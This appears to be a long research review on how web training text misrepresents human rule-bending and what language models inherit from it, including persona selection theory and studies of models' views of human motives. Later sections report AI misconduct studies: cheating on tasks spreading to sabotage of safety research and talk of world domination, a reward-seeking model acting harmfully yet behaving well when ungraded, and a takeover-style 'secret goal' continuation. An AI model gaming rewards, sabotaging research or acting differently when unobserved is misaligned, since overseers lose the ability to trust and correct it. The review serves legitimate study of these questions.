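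*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four toxicity filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual words, and two are classifiers trained on abusive comments. None of them screens for dishonesty, so a sentence such as "I always round my mileage up", which contains no slurs, sexual words or abuse, should pass all four.

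The audit offers some evidence that such text gets past filters. The researchers took about 257,000 sentences that no filter had flagged and ran them through Qwen3Guard, a program that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. Of the sentences it judged unsafe, it classed 24.0% as non-violent illegal acts and 17.1% as unethical acts. But none of the three screening programs in the audit judged more than 10,800 sentences unsafe, so the two categories together cover less than 2% of the text. They also include text that doesn't describe anyone's conduct, such as an advertisement for cannabis sweets. And the sample came from pages that mention gender or regional origin, which may not be typical of the web.

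Filters probably remove mainly the coarse accounts. A word list could flag a participant's account of a brawl, an explicit confession of an affair or a prison memoir full of slurs, but it would usually let through a newspaper report of the same events. If so, filtering removes some participants' accounts of serious misconduct but keeps reporters' accounts of it. That would change the voice and motives in the record more than the number of offences.

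Filters of this kind also discard a good deal of harmless text. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text may be lower.

A word list does the most damage when one listed word removes a whole page, because a single reply can then delete a long forum thread. When Gowtham and colleagues compared versions of their filters for FLUX, dropping a list of bad words and deleting more of the unwanted lines individually raised the surviving text from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens. They attribute the gain mainly to dropping the list. They still block websites associated with adult content before examining the text. Adult material makes up 0.63% of FLUX, compared with 1.1% of WebOrganizer's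 corpus. Blocking entire sites would remove most explicit accounts of sexual misconduct, along with pornography that breaks no rule.

Developers also delete near-identical copies of text, which removed about a third of the data in FLUX. If 200 local papers ran the same news agency report of a murder, only a copy or two would remain, but if 200 reporters each wrote their own article about it, all 200 would remain. Deduplication should therefore reduce the advantage of newsworthy crimes but not remove it.

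### Pages on which nobody breaks a rule

Product pages, company announcements and organisations' "about us" pages make up 16.6% of WebOrganizer's tokens. Tutorials, encyclopedia-style articles and academic writing make up another 9.9%. Few of these pages report how anyone behaved on a particular occasion, so, like manuals, they mostly don't count towards the text share.

Business and advice pages show people at their most presentable. A van-hire page is written for customers who return the van on time with a full tank, and a guide to tax returns is written for readers who declare everything. Staff profiles mention employees' passion for customer service, but not whether they take office supplies home. None of these pages gives a rate of compliance, but a reader who knew people only from them would have little reason to suspect anyone of bending the rules.

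There are exceptions, such as an instruction in Stranisci and colleagues' sample to switch off antivirus software before installing a pirated program. People have written guides to getting round most rules that people find irritating, and each guide is some evidence that people want to do so. Nobody seems to have counted how many tutorials are of this kind.

### An estimate of the whole

To measure this directly, researchers would take a random sample of a training corpus, find every account in it of a situation where a rule applied, and record whether the person kept the rule. No such study seems to exist. Wettig and colleagues, reviewing earlier audits of training data, mention toxicity, duplication, personal information and licensing, but not conduct. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer. It traces which training documents match the moral reasoning of an open model, OLMo 2, and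 finds that high-volume web data dominates the matches. But it examines where the reasoning might come from, not how people in the documents behave.

Without a direct count, the best available method is to calculate an estimate using some invented inputs. The earlier formula gives the text share for one set of accounts. For a whole corpus, the text share is the average across genres, weighted by how many accounts each genre supplies. The number of accounts a genre supplies depends on its measured share of the text and on how many accounts it contains per word, which has not been measured.

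The table below estimates the text share for two imaginary rules. The first is serious and rarely broken, with people being violent in one encounter out of 1,000. The second is minor and often broken, with employees padding 40% of their expense claims. Each rule has a guarded set of assumptions, in which writers hide a lot and editors show restraint, and a candid set. The token shares come from grouping WebOrganizer's formats, and every other number is an assumption. Only the ratios between the densities matter.

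| Genre | Share of tokens (measured) | Density of accounts (assumed) | Accounts that show violence, guarded / candid (assumed) | Accounts that show padding, guarded / candid (assumed) | Likely direction (judged from earlier evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs and profiles | 24.0% | 10 | 0% / 0.1% | 10% / 40% | Understates petty offences |
| Organisations' and product pages | 16.6% | 1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Understates |
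| Reference, academic and how-to text | 9.9% | 1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Understates |
| Comment sections and forums | 9.1% | 10 | 0% / 1% | 50% / 80% | Overstates disputed conduct |
| News articles | 9.0% | 10 | 2% / 10% | 30% / 60% | Overstates grave offences |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 10 | 0% / 2% | 15% / 50% | Mixed |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 20 | 5% / 20% | 40% / 60% | Overstates grave offences |
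| Everything else | 23.0% | 1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Unknown |

Each genre's weight is its share multiplied by its density. Blogs have a weight of 24.0 × 10 = 240 out of a total of about 575, so they supply 42% of all accounts, while news supplies 16%. The text share is the average, using these weights, of the percentage of accounts in each genre that show a violation. The same assumptions can be applied to the mixes that the two quality filters leave.

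| | Violence, guarded | Violence, candid | Padding, guarded | Padding, candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text share before quality filtering | 0.6% | 3.3% | 21% | 48% |
| Text share after FineWeb-Edu | 0.5% | 3.0% | 19% | 46% |
| Text share after DCLM | 0.9% | 4.2% | 24% | 52% |
| Conduct rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |

Text overstates the rare, grave offence in every version, by a factor of 5 to about 40. It understates the common, petty offence by nearly half under the guarded assumptions and overstates it a little under the candid ones.

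The mix of genres, which is the measured part of the estimate, matters least. Switching from one filter to another changes the figure for padding by about six percentage points, while switching from guarded to candid changes it by 27. More precise audits of genre would therefore do little to settle the question unless they also recorded what the people in the text do. This comparison assumes that a filter changes only the mix of genres, which is doubtful for DCLM.

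### The assumptions that decide the answer

The finding that text overstates violence is hard to overturn. Even if violence appeared only in news, and never in fiction or any other genre, text would still overstate it if more than about one news account in 160 described an attack. In Mastrorocco and Ornaghi's study of American local television, crime appeared in 22% of local stories, and most of those crimes were violent. Web news also covers sport, business and gadgets, but attacks would have to be far rarer there than on local television to fall below one account in 160.

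The result for padding depends heavily on blogs, because they supply many of the accounts. If every other candid assumption stays the same, text overstates padding only when more than about 20% of blog accounts of expense claims show it. No study gives the true figure. Between 10% and 74% of the cheaters in the earlier studies admitted it, but they were asked directly, and bloggers are not.

The other decisive assumption is that product pages, reference text and everything else have one-tenth of a blog's density of accounts. The density would be higher if a reader or a model counted the well-behaved customers and employees on these pages as ordinary evidence of conduct. At a little over a third of a blog's density, the candid estimate for padding falls to 40%, which matches the conduct rate. At higher densities, text understates padding even when bloggers are frank. At a blog's full density,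 the candid estimate falls to 27%, and the guarded estimate for violence falls to about 0.4%, still well above the true rate of 0.1%.

The estimate has at least two other weaknesses. It uses the same densities for both rules, although web pages describe far more meetings between people than expense claims, and a forum for accountants would have a different ratio. It also counts an account as showing compliance whenever nobody in it breaks the rule. That seems fair for violence, since a blog post about a peaceful dinner does show people being peaceful. It is less fair for padding expense claims, because a blogger who mentions a business trip but not the receipts hasn't told the reader much about whether the claim was honest.

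On present evidence, it seems safe to say that web text exaggerates how often people commit rare, grave offences. I lean towards thinking it understates common, petty ones, mainly because bloggers and companies write so much and have little reason to mention them. But a modest change in how frank bloggers are would reverse that judgement.

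## What a model that imitates text should be expected to inherit

A language model copies the distribution of its training text, and that text misstates how often people bend rules. We should therefore expect the model, when it acts, to bend rules more often than people do where text overstates rule-bending, and less often where text understates it.

Web text exaggerates rare, grave offences and probably understates common, petty ones. A model that inherited both errors would be more violent than people but less prone to petty offences such as padding expense claims. The argument therefore doesn't predict whether a model would be better or worse than people overall. It also assumes, without saying so, that a model does what its text describes people doing. Writing a convincing murder scene is not an act of violence, and learning to write one doesn't obviously make a model more likely to help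 someone commit murder.

### Copying frequencies

Early language models often treated the most common phrase as true, but a model can copy the frequencies in its training text without doing so. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana". When Liu and colleagues prompted RoBERTa for the colour of most bananas, it ranked green first.

Larger models relied slightly less on such counts. With five worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between PaLM's answers and the phrase counts fell from 0.62 in the smallest version to 0.60 in the largest, while the correlation with people's judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

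A model can correct for some of what writers leave out when they have no motive to lie about the subject, as with bananas. Concealed rule-bending may be harder to correct for, because a false account can look just like an honest one.

A model that correctly says bananas are yellow when asked should still write "green banana" fairly often when it continues a recipe, because a cook has a reason to mention that fruit is unripe. The same model can therefore give an accurate estimate and write a biased story.

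Even a model whose probabilities exactly match its text needn't misbehave at the same rate as the people in that text. If a padded expense claim is 40% likely and an honest one 60%, a system that always outputs the likelier continuation never pads, but it always pads if the figures are reversed. Long tasks can also raise the rate. A model with an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step has a 63% chance of breaking at least one in 100 steps.

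### Beliefs, know-how, habits and character

A model could inherit four different things from text, and the bias in text affects each of them differently. One is beliefs about how often people bend rules, meaning the estimates that the model's answers imply. A model that greatly overestimated expense fraud might advise a manager to distrust honest staff. The model could still behave honestly itself, just as an auditor who suspects everybody can be honest.

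A model's knowledge of how people bend rules depends much less on the share of text that describes rule-bending. It may learn more from one detailed court judgment about false invoices than from a thousand novels in which somebody "cooks the books". It also needs much of this knowledge to detect fraud.

Pretraining directly trains a model to continue a document in the way it began. A base model given the first half of a scam email will probably write the second half, regardless of how it would answer if asked whether scams are wrong.

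An assistant may also acquire a default character, meaning the way it behaves when the prompt gives it no other role. People who worry that crime stories will corrupt models are mostly worried about this default character. But it depends on which people and machines in the text the assistant comes to resemble, and those may not be typical of the text as a whole.

### One expense claim in three documents

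The overall rate of rule-bending in text can be a poor guide to behaviour. In an invented example, an employee fills in an expense form for a taxi ride on a business trip. The employee enters a false figure in 60% of such scenes in thrillers, because the plot requires a secret, in 1% of those in company manuals, as a warning, and in 95% of those in anonymous confessions.

If the training text contains 20 scenes from thrillers, 70 from manuals and 10 from confessions, about 22% of the scenes show a false claim. A model that continues each document to match its genre wouldn't produce false claims at that rate in any of the three. Doubling the number of manual scenes would cut the overall rate to about 13%, but it needn't change how the model continues a confession.

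Context can strongly affect how well a model answers questions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that saw each document's web address during the first 90% of their training. One of them answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts.

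Putting Wikipedia's address first also made the model's free writing less toxic, and it did the same for an ordinary model to a lesser extent. During training, random strings worked as well as real addresses as long as each website kept its own string, so the benefit apparently came from marking which documents belong together. These models are small by current standards, and toxicity isn't the same as rule-bending, but their behaviour changed even though their training text stayed the same.

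When somebody asks an AI assistant to fill in a real expense claim, the prompt probably looks more like an office email or a web form than a thriller or a confession. The rate of expense padding in that sort of text should therefore matter more than the rate in text as a whole.

### When the text is itself the conduct

Some rule-bending is done in writing, so the training text contains the act itself. If a driver's letter to an insurer hides the fact that he was speeding, the letter is itself a misleading insurance claim. A model's training data would contain few descriptions of speeding but many examples of misleading claims if it included many such letters.

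Sales puffery, plagiarism and excuses are kinds of rule-bending that happen in the text itself. A seller who calls an ordinary kettle revolutionary will never admit to exaggerating, but the exaggeration is on the page. Concealment therefore can't keep this kind of rule-bending out of the text. Selection can still keep some of it out of a model's training data, since developers filter out some pages and most private messages never reach the web.

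Simple imitation is most plausible when people bend rules through writing itself, because the model can copy the act directly instead of learning it from a description. A model might rarely pad an expense claim but readily oversell a product or make up an excuse for unfinished work.

Tax audits, victim surveys and criminology papers in the training text could correct a model's estimates of how often people bend rules, but better estimates may have little effect on its stories or its conduct. A crime novelist who knows how rare murder is still writes about murders, because the plot depends on them.

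Logs of actions differ from stories about them. Records of chess games contain very few illegal moves, while a short story about a chess tournament may well involve cheating. The saved history of a software project shows that a programmer deleted a failing test, even if the programmer never mentioned it, along with thousands of dull changes that broke no rule.

An AI agent that edits files and runs commands produces text that looks more like a log than a story, so logs may be a better guide to its conduct than novels are. But people can falsify logs, as the aircraft mechanics did, and the deleted test isn't marked as cheating in a software history.

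### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the fullest account of how a default character might form. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what somebody will write next requires some model of that person. Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

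*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* illustrates the idea with a rude character called Larry and two others who are more helpful. Training on helpful replies makes replies like Larry's less likely, but it doesn't necessarily remove Larry from the model.

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character in other ways. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, although the two seem unrelated.

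A made-up calculation shows how the bias in text could matter. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being an ordinary employee and 1% to its being a crook. Developers then train it on one reply in which the Assistant pads an expense claim. In the training text, crooks pad 90% of their claims, but ordinary employees pad only 1% of theirs, because they rarely write about the times they do. The probability that the Assistant is a crook rises to about 48%. If the text had shown ordinary employees padding 40% of their claims, that probability would have risen to only about 2%.

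If text leaves out the petty rule-bending of decent people, a model trained on it could therefore learn to associate petty breaches with bad character. It might then move from small offences to grave ones more readily than people do. This is a conjecture about which offences appear together in text, which the text share doesn't measure. Real training is also more complicated than the calculation. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict view that post-training only reweights characters the model already had.

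Bad behaviour reveals less about character when a user asks for it. If the user wants a padded claim to test an audit program, an ordinary employee would write one too. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which explicit requests of this kind stopped the effects of insecure code from spreading.

Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to teach. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

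Text about machines may shape an assistant more than the amount of it would suggest. A comment on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post critical of relying on personas, quotes an Anthropic article saying that Claude most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. If so, counting how often people pad expenses or rob banks in training text may miss some of the text that most influences the assistant.

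Studies of models' internal workings also support the theory. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a "toxic persona" pattern inside GPT-4o that controlled the broad misbehaviour that followed narrow training more than any other pattern did. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. They also cite research that found a pattern associated with the Assistant in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But they warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly be finding the older ones.

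### How much of the behaviour the character explains

Anthropic's shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, says the theory explains an important part of how current assistants behave. Anthropic is less confident that the theory is complete or will stay accurate as post-training grows.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what else might be involved. At one extreme, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.

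Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might determine which character appears. A model might be able to simulate one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn either to make the 2025 character lie or to switch to the 2020 character. Switching would deceive users even though neither character says anything dishonest.

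A test with an imaginary coin suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Researchers wrote a user's message that promised a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request for a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave heads and tails about even odds. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text outside its own lines, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own.

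The theory may also explain some results too easily. Most insecure code presumably comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had produced a clumsy but harmless model, that result might have seemed to fit the theory too. Defenders can answer that the training examples looked more like sabotage than carelessness. A commenter on *RL creates split personas* was similarly unsure what the theory would have predicted in advance about models that try to please whatever is grading them.

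In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. *RL creates split personas* argues that when a task rewards cheating, the model learns both that cheating is fine in general and that it is fine in tasks like that one. Other training weakens or cancels the general lesson, but part of the specific one survives. The model then behaves like different characters in different settings, and may even act on different beliefs. The post presents no new experiments, but it cites a case in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that a certain step would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

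*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude model trained on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes. The model took harmful actions in pursuit of a high score but appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader. By contrast, Anthropic describes an earlier case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Learning to cheat can apparently change a model's whole character or only its conduct in certain settings.

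The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes a related objection to attributing minds to these systems: no coherent set of mental states consistently explains their behaviour.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already incomplete. A model that drafts an answer, writes "wait", drafts another and picks the better one is using a procedure that isn't specific to any character. Character can still affect which answers it drafts and picks. For example, a friendly robot on its way to the coffee machine won't choose to kick a baby aside. But the post argues that enough reinforcement learning would take a model beyond any character in its training text, and human rates of rule-bending would then be a poor guide to its behavior.

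### What each view predicts

These views overlap, and more than one could be right about the same model. They differ most clearly on which changes in training or prompting would alter its behavior.

| View | What should change a model's conduct | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | The overall share of accounts that show rule-bending | Conduct stays the same after a large change in that share |
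| Copying in context | The kind of document that the prompt resembles | The model bends rules equally often in every kind of document |
| Persona selection | Evidence about the Assistant's character, including stories about AI | Training in one kind of misconduct rarely spreads to others that the same sort of character would commit |
| Split personas | Rewards for misconduct in particular kinds of task | Misconduct spreads evenly to tasks that never rewarded it |
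| Machinery beyond any character | The amount and aims of reinforcement learning | Heavily trained models respond to changes in text as much as lightly trained ones |

A good test of simple copying would be to add a million reports of human burglaries to the training text. If simple copying is right, the assistant should become less law-abiding. Persona selection predicts a larger effect from a million stories about AI assistants that cheat their users. If models copy in context, the burglary reports should mainly change how they write crime news.

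Asking a model how many employees pad their expenses tests only its beliefs. To test its habits or character, researchers have to give it an expense form to fill out and a reason to cheat.

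## Tests of what language models assume about people

Many studies have compared what models assume about people with human data, which are nearly always opinions, survey answers or laboratory choices, and hardly ever records of broken rules. These comparisons can show that models describe people more or less favorably than people do, but they are much weaker evidence about which description is right.

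### A doctor who reports a colleague

The most detailed comparison is about motives and uses a scenario by Brotzeller and colleagues. In it, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rate 12 statements about Bauer's reasons on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate someone.

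In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the scenario to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and compared its ratings with those of two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. The model answered as 200 simulated respondents per version, with ages, genders and student status patterned on those of the human participants.

When Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and the wish to harm roughly half a point to a point lower. It also rated duty higher than people did when Bauer went outside the clinic, by 0.60 points for reporting to the authorities and 1.36 points for reporting to the newspaper. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same direction on concern, self-interest and harm,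 though in some cases by only about 0.1 points.

When Bauer kept quiet, the model gave lower ratings than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others.

The gap between how often people and Gemma attributed malice was wider without a list of motives. In a separate scenario, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers. Brotzeller and colleagues asked 201 other participants to explain in their own words why Stephan acted as he did. Across the four versions of the scenario, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times per version, and 0 to 1% of its completions mentioned such a wish.

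The model could bring up malice when the prompt included a motive. After Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, 55% to 93% of completions mentioned malice. The figure stayed at 0 to 7% when they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair.

### Missing malice and added virtue

A model might rate malice low because it doesn't connect malice with the scenario, or because it was post-trained not to accuse people who report fraud. Both would produce the same ratings, so Wu and Shi also examined the model's internal state.

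As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to those numbers to detect one feature of the text. Wu and Shi fitted one probe per motive, using 70 everyday events. They wrote each event in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They applied the probes at the point where the model was about to give its rating, so they could compare the probes' outputs directly with the rating.

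To do that, they put both on one scale. A score of 1 matches the texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches the texts that state its opposite. These are the scores when Bauer went to the compliance office:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

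For self-interest and the wish to harm, the internal reading and the rating were both close to zero, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The model therefore doesn't seem to detect malice and then hide it. For duty and concern, the rating was well above the internal reading, so the model added virtue when it answered. Its rating for duty was above 1, which means it rated Bauer as more dutiful than people described in texts as acting from duty.

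The probe's reading for malice rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario included Bauer's wish to harm the colleague. The probe can therefore detect malice, which makes a low reading informative. Giving Bauer a reason for resentment, without stating the motive, raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Wu and Shi also pushed the model's internal numbers towards malice until its average rating for the wish to harm matched the human one. This brought its rating for self-interest close to the human level too, but made it overrate concern for others even more. No single adjustment of this kind reproduced the human ratings for all four motives.

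A probe finds only the kind of pattern it was built to find, so the model may hold information about malice in some other form. The internal results also come from one model of modest size. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of the Claude models in the same way, so similar ratings from those models could have a different cause.

### The human ratings are guesses too

Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, so the model and the people in both samples were all guessing. The gap between them is a difference of opinion. People could be too suspicious of whistleblowers, just as the public was wrong about which lost wallets would be returned.

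Human opinion also varies with the sample. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), an earlier study of the same scenario, found that people who read the events as something they had only heard about rated duty 0.34 points lower than people who read them as recent events on their own team. The two groups also differed in age and recruitment, so the wording may not be the reason. Five models given both versions, with matching simulated respondents, hardly changed their ratings.

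Wu and Dreher tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models. On average, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower. People rated a physician who reported fraud as no more concerned for others than one who kept silent, but all five models rated the one who reported it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The models' judgments about which choices showed good character mostly matched people's, so comparing only those judgments would have missed the disagreement about motives.

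Neither study tested models' estimates of how many doctors bill for services they haven't provided, which is the rule-bending in the story. A model could rate whistleblowers favorably and still estimate that fraudulent billing is very common.

### Too rational

Other tests suggest that models misjudge people in a different way. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and other 2024 models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers had human answers to 9,831 such problems.

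When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for humans were. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy and matched neither people nor the payoff rule well.

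People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, models and people inferred what somebody liked from what that person had chosen, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the human ones at 0.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may contribute to the models' mistake, because editors remove errors and faulty logic from books and articles before publication, which would make people look more logical than they are.

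Rationality in this sense conflicts with honesty in a cheating experiment. Someone who cared only about the payoff would report a six on every private die roll, but Abeler and colleagues found that people take only a fraction of what they could. A model that expected people to maximise their winnings would therefore overestimate cheating, while one that expected them to act from duty, as Gemma did with Dr Bauer, would underestimate it. The gamble and whistleblower results suggest opposite errors, but neither study was about cheating.

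### Too strict

Models also seem to predict more punishment than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), 871 people read short scenarios in which someone broke a social norm, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, and said how observers would react. The 450 scenarios came from Social Chemistry 101, which drew many of its situations from Reddit.

Doing nothing made up 22% of the reactions people predicted from observers who were family or close friends, 38% from coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% from strangers. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and verbal confrontation than people did, though four of them shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger. When the researchers asked how observers ought to react, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

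The human answers in this study are again expectations. Rai and colleagues didn't observe people jumping queues and count how many bystanders objected. If people underestimate how often others step in, the models' answers could be more accurate than the human answers.

What people choose to write about could explain the result. They are more likely to post about a row in a supermarket than about a bystander who said nothing, so text would overstate how often people enforce rules, just as it overstates how often they commit murder. But all six models had been through post-training, so the study can't separate this explanation from the effects of training a model to oppose bad behaviour.

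Some models also judge the offence itself more harshly than people do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected moral ratings in which negative numbers mean an act is wrong. People rated copying a classmate's exam answers −2.24 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.8. In the norm-violation study, by contrast, two of the three leading commercial models judged wrongness about as people did, and Claude was more lenient.

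GPT-4o-mini's harsh ratings may have been partly a response to familiar wording. It rated closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour at −3.47 and closing it on "an elderly mosquito" at −3.28, while people rated the second act as mildly good. Stronger current models would probably distinguish the two cases, but the example shows that a model's ratings of stock situations may not reflect a settled view of human nature.

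A similar tendency to punish appears in games where players pay into a shared pot. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) let groups of model-controlled players decide how much to contribute. Human groups typically start generously and give less over time, a decline that ten of the eleven models failed to reproduce. When the model-controlled players could pay to punish each other, they did so in a median of 97% of runs. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared.

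A charitable view of people's motives is compatible with a harsh view of their offences, because both fit a world where most people take rules seriously. In such a world, people report fraud out of duty and confront those who break norms. Gossip fits less well, since the people in the study expected observers to gossip but didn't approve of it.

### Flattering self-descriptions

Models also describe themselves in flattering terms, as survey respondents do. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a standard 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. GPT-4 scored near the middle of most scales when given one question at a time, but when given 20 at a time it scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism, by an average of 1.2 human standard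 deviations.

This is probably because a larger batch of questions looks more like a personality test. Given only five questions, GPT-4 could identify their source more than 90% of the time, and telling it that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Rewording every question in the negative roughly halved the bias, so part of the bias may come from a tendency to agree.

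These models are now several generations old, and the study measured how they described themselves, not people in general. The result still matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents, because those respondents may also describe themselves too favorably. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found a similar bias in simulated group conversations, which contained more agreement, praise and optimism than real ones. The characters also tended to have the jobs people want rather than the jobs they have.

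Even a model that matched human respondents perfectly could understate how much people bend rules. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that the human data used to improve such simulations usually contain social desirability bias. In Höglinger and Jann's online prediction game, only about a tenth of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. If there were no false confessions, a model that predicted those answers perfectly would put cheating at about a tenth of the real rate.

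### Is the source text or post-training?

Base models should make these errors too if the errors come from text, but should be closer to people if the errors come from post-training. Several studies have compared base and post-trained models, though none focuses on rule-bending.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests and introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual answers. In almost every direct comparison, base models gave those answers a higher probability than their post-trained versions did.

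The average gap was small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training. But in the Qwen family of open models, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Post-training can also have the opposite effect, since a model that developers trained further on people's responses in experiments predicted people better than its base model did, even in new experiments.

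*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a larger gap in multi-round games. The study compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated two-player games. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

The persuasion game is the closest to everyday dishonesty. A seller profits from every sale, and the human buyer has to decide whether to believe the seller's message about the product's quality. The base models' advantage was greater when the seller knew the quality, and so could lie about it, than when the seller didn't.

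In games with a single round, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and it was also better at predicting choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from how people act towards how they should act, especially once players have a history of favours and grudges.

"Should" has two meanings in that argument, and they can conflict. Human raters reward answers that are fair and cooperative. But for the single-round games, Shapira and colleagues checked against the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player. A model could move towards this standard by expecting people to be more selfish, so the result doesn't show that post-training makes models expect people to be nicer.

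The main measure was also a correlation, which shows whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices but not whether they are too high or too low. If people cooperate 30% of the time in one situation and 50% in another, a model that predicts 60% and 80% gets a perfect correlation while overestimating cooperation by 30 percentage points in both.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with the full spread of human answers in 20 datasets. On a scale where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely and 100 is a perfect match, the best of the 45 models scored 40.8. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where human answers were most divided.

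Even the best models did very poorly at predicting people's answers to a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. They often did worse than a guess that treats every answer as equally likely. Hu and colleagues link this to training that discourages objectionable views, which would mean the models expect too little cynicism. That is plausible, but a low score alone doesn't show whether they expect too little or too much.

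Another problem is that SimBench read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked post-trained models to state percentages. This difference in method could account for some of the difference between the two kinds of model.

*Emulate or Estimate* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of asking on both kinds of model, using three pairs of open models and 59 questions about economic opinions from a Pew survey. In one task, the model answered as individual participants, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the model directly estimated what share of people would choose each answer.

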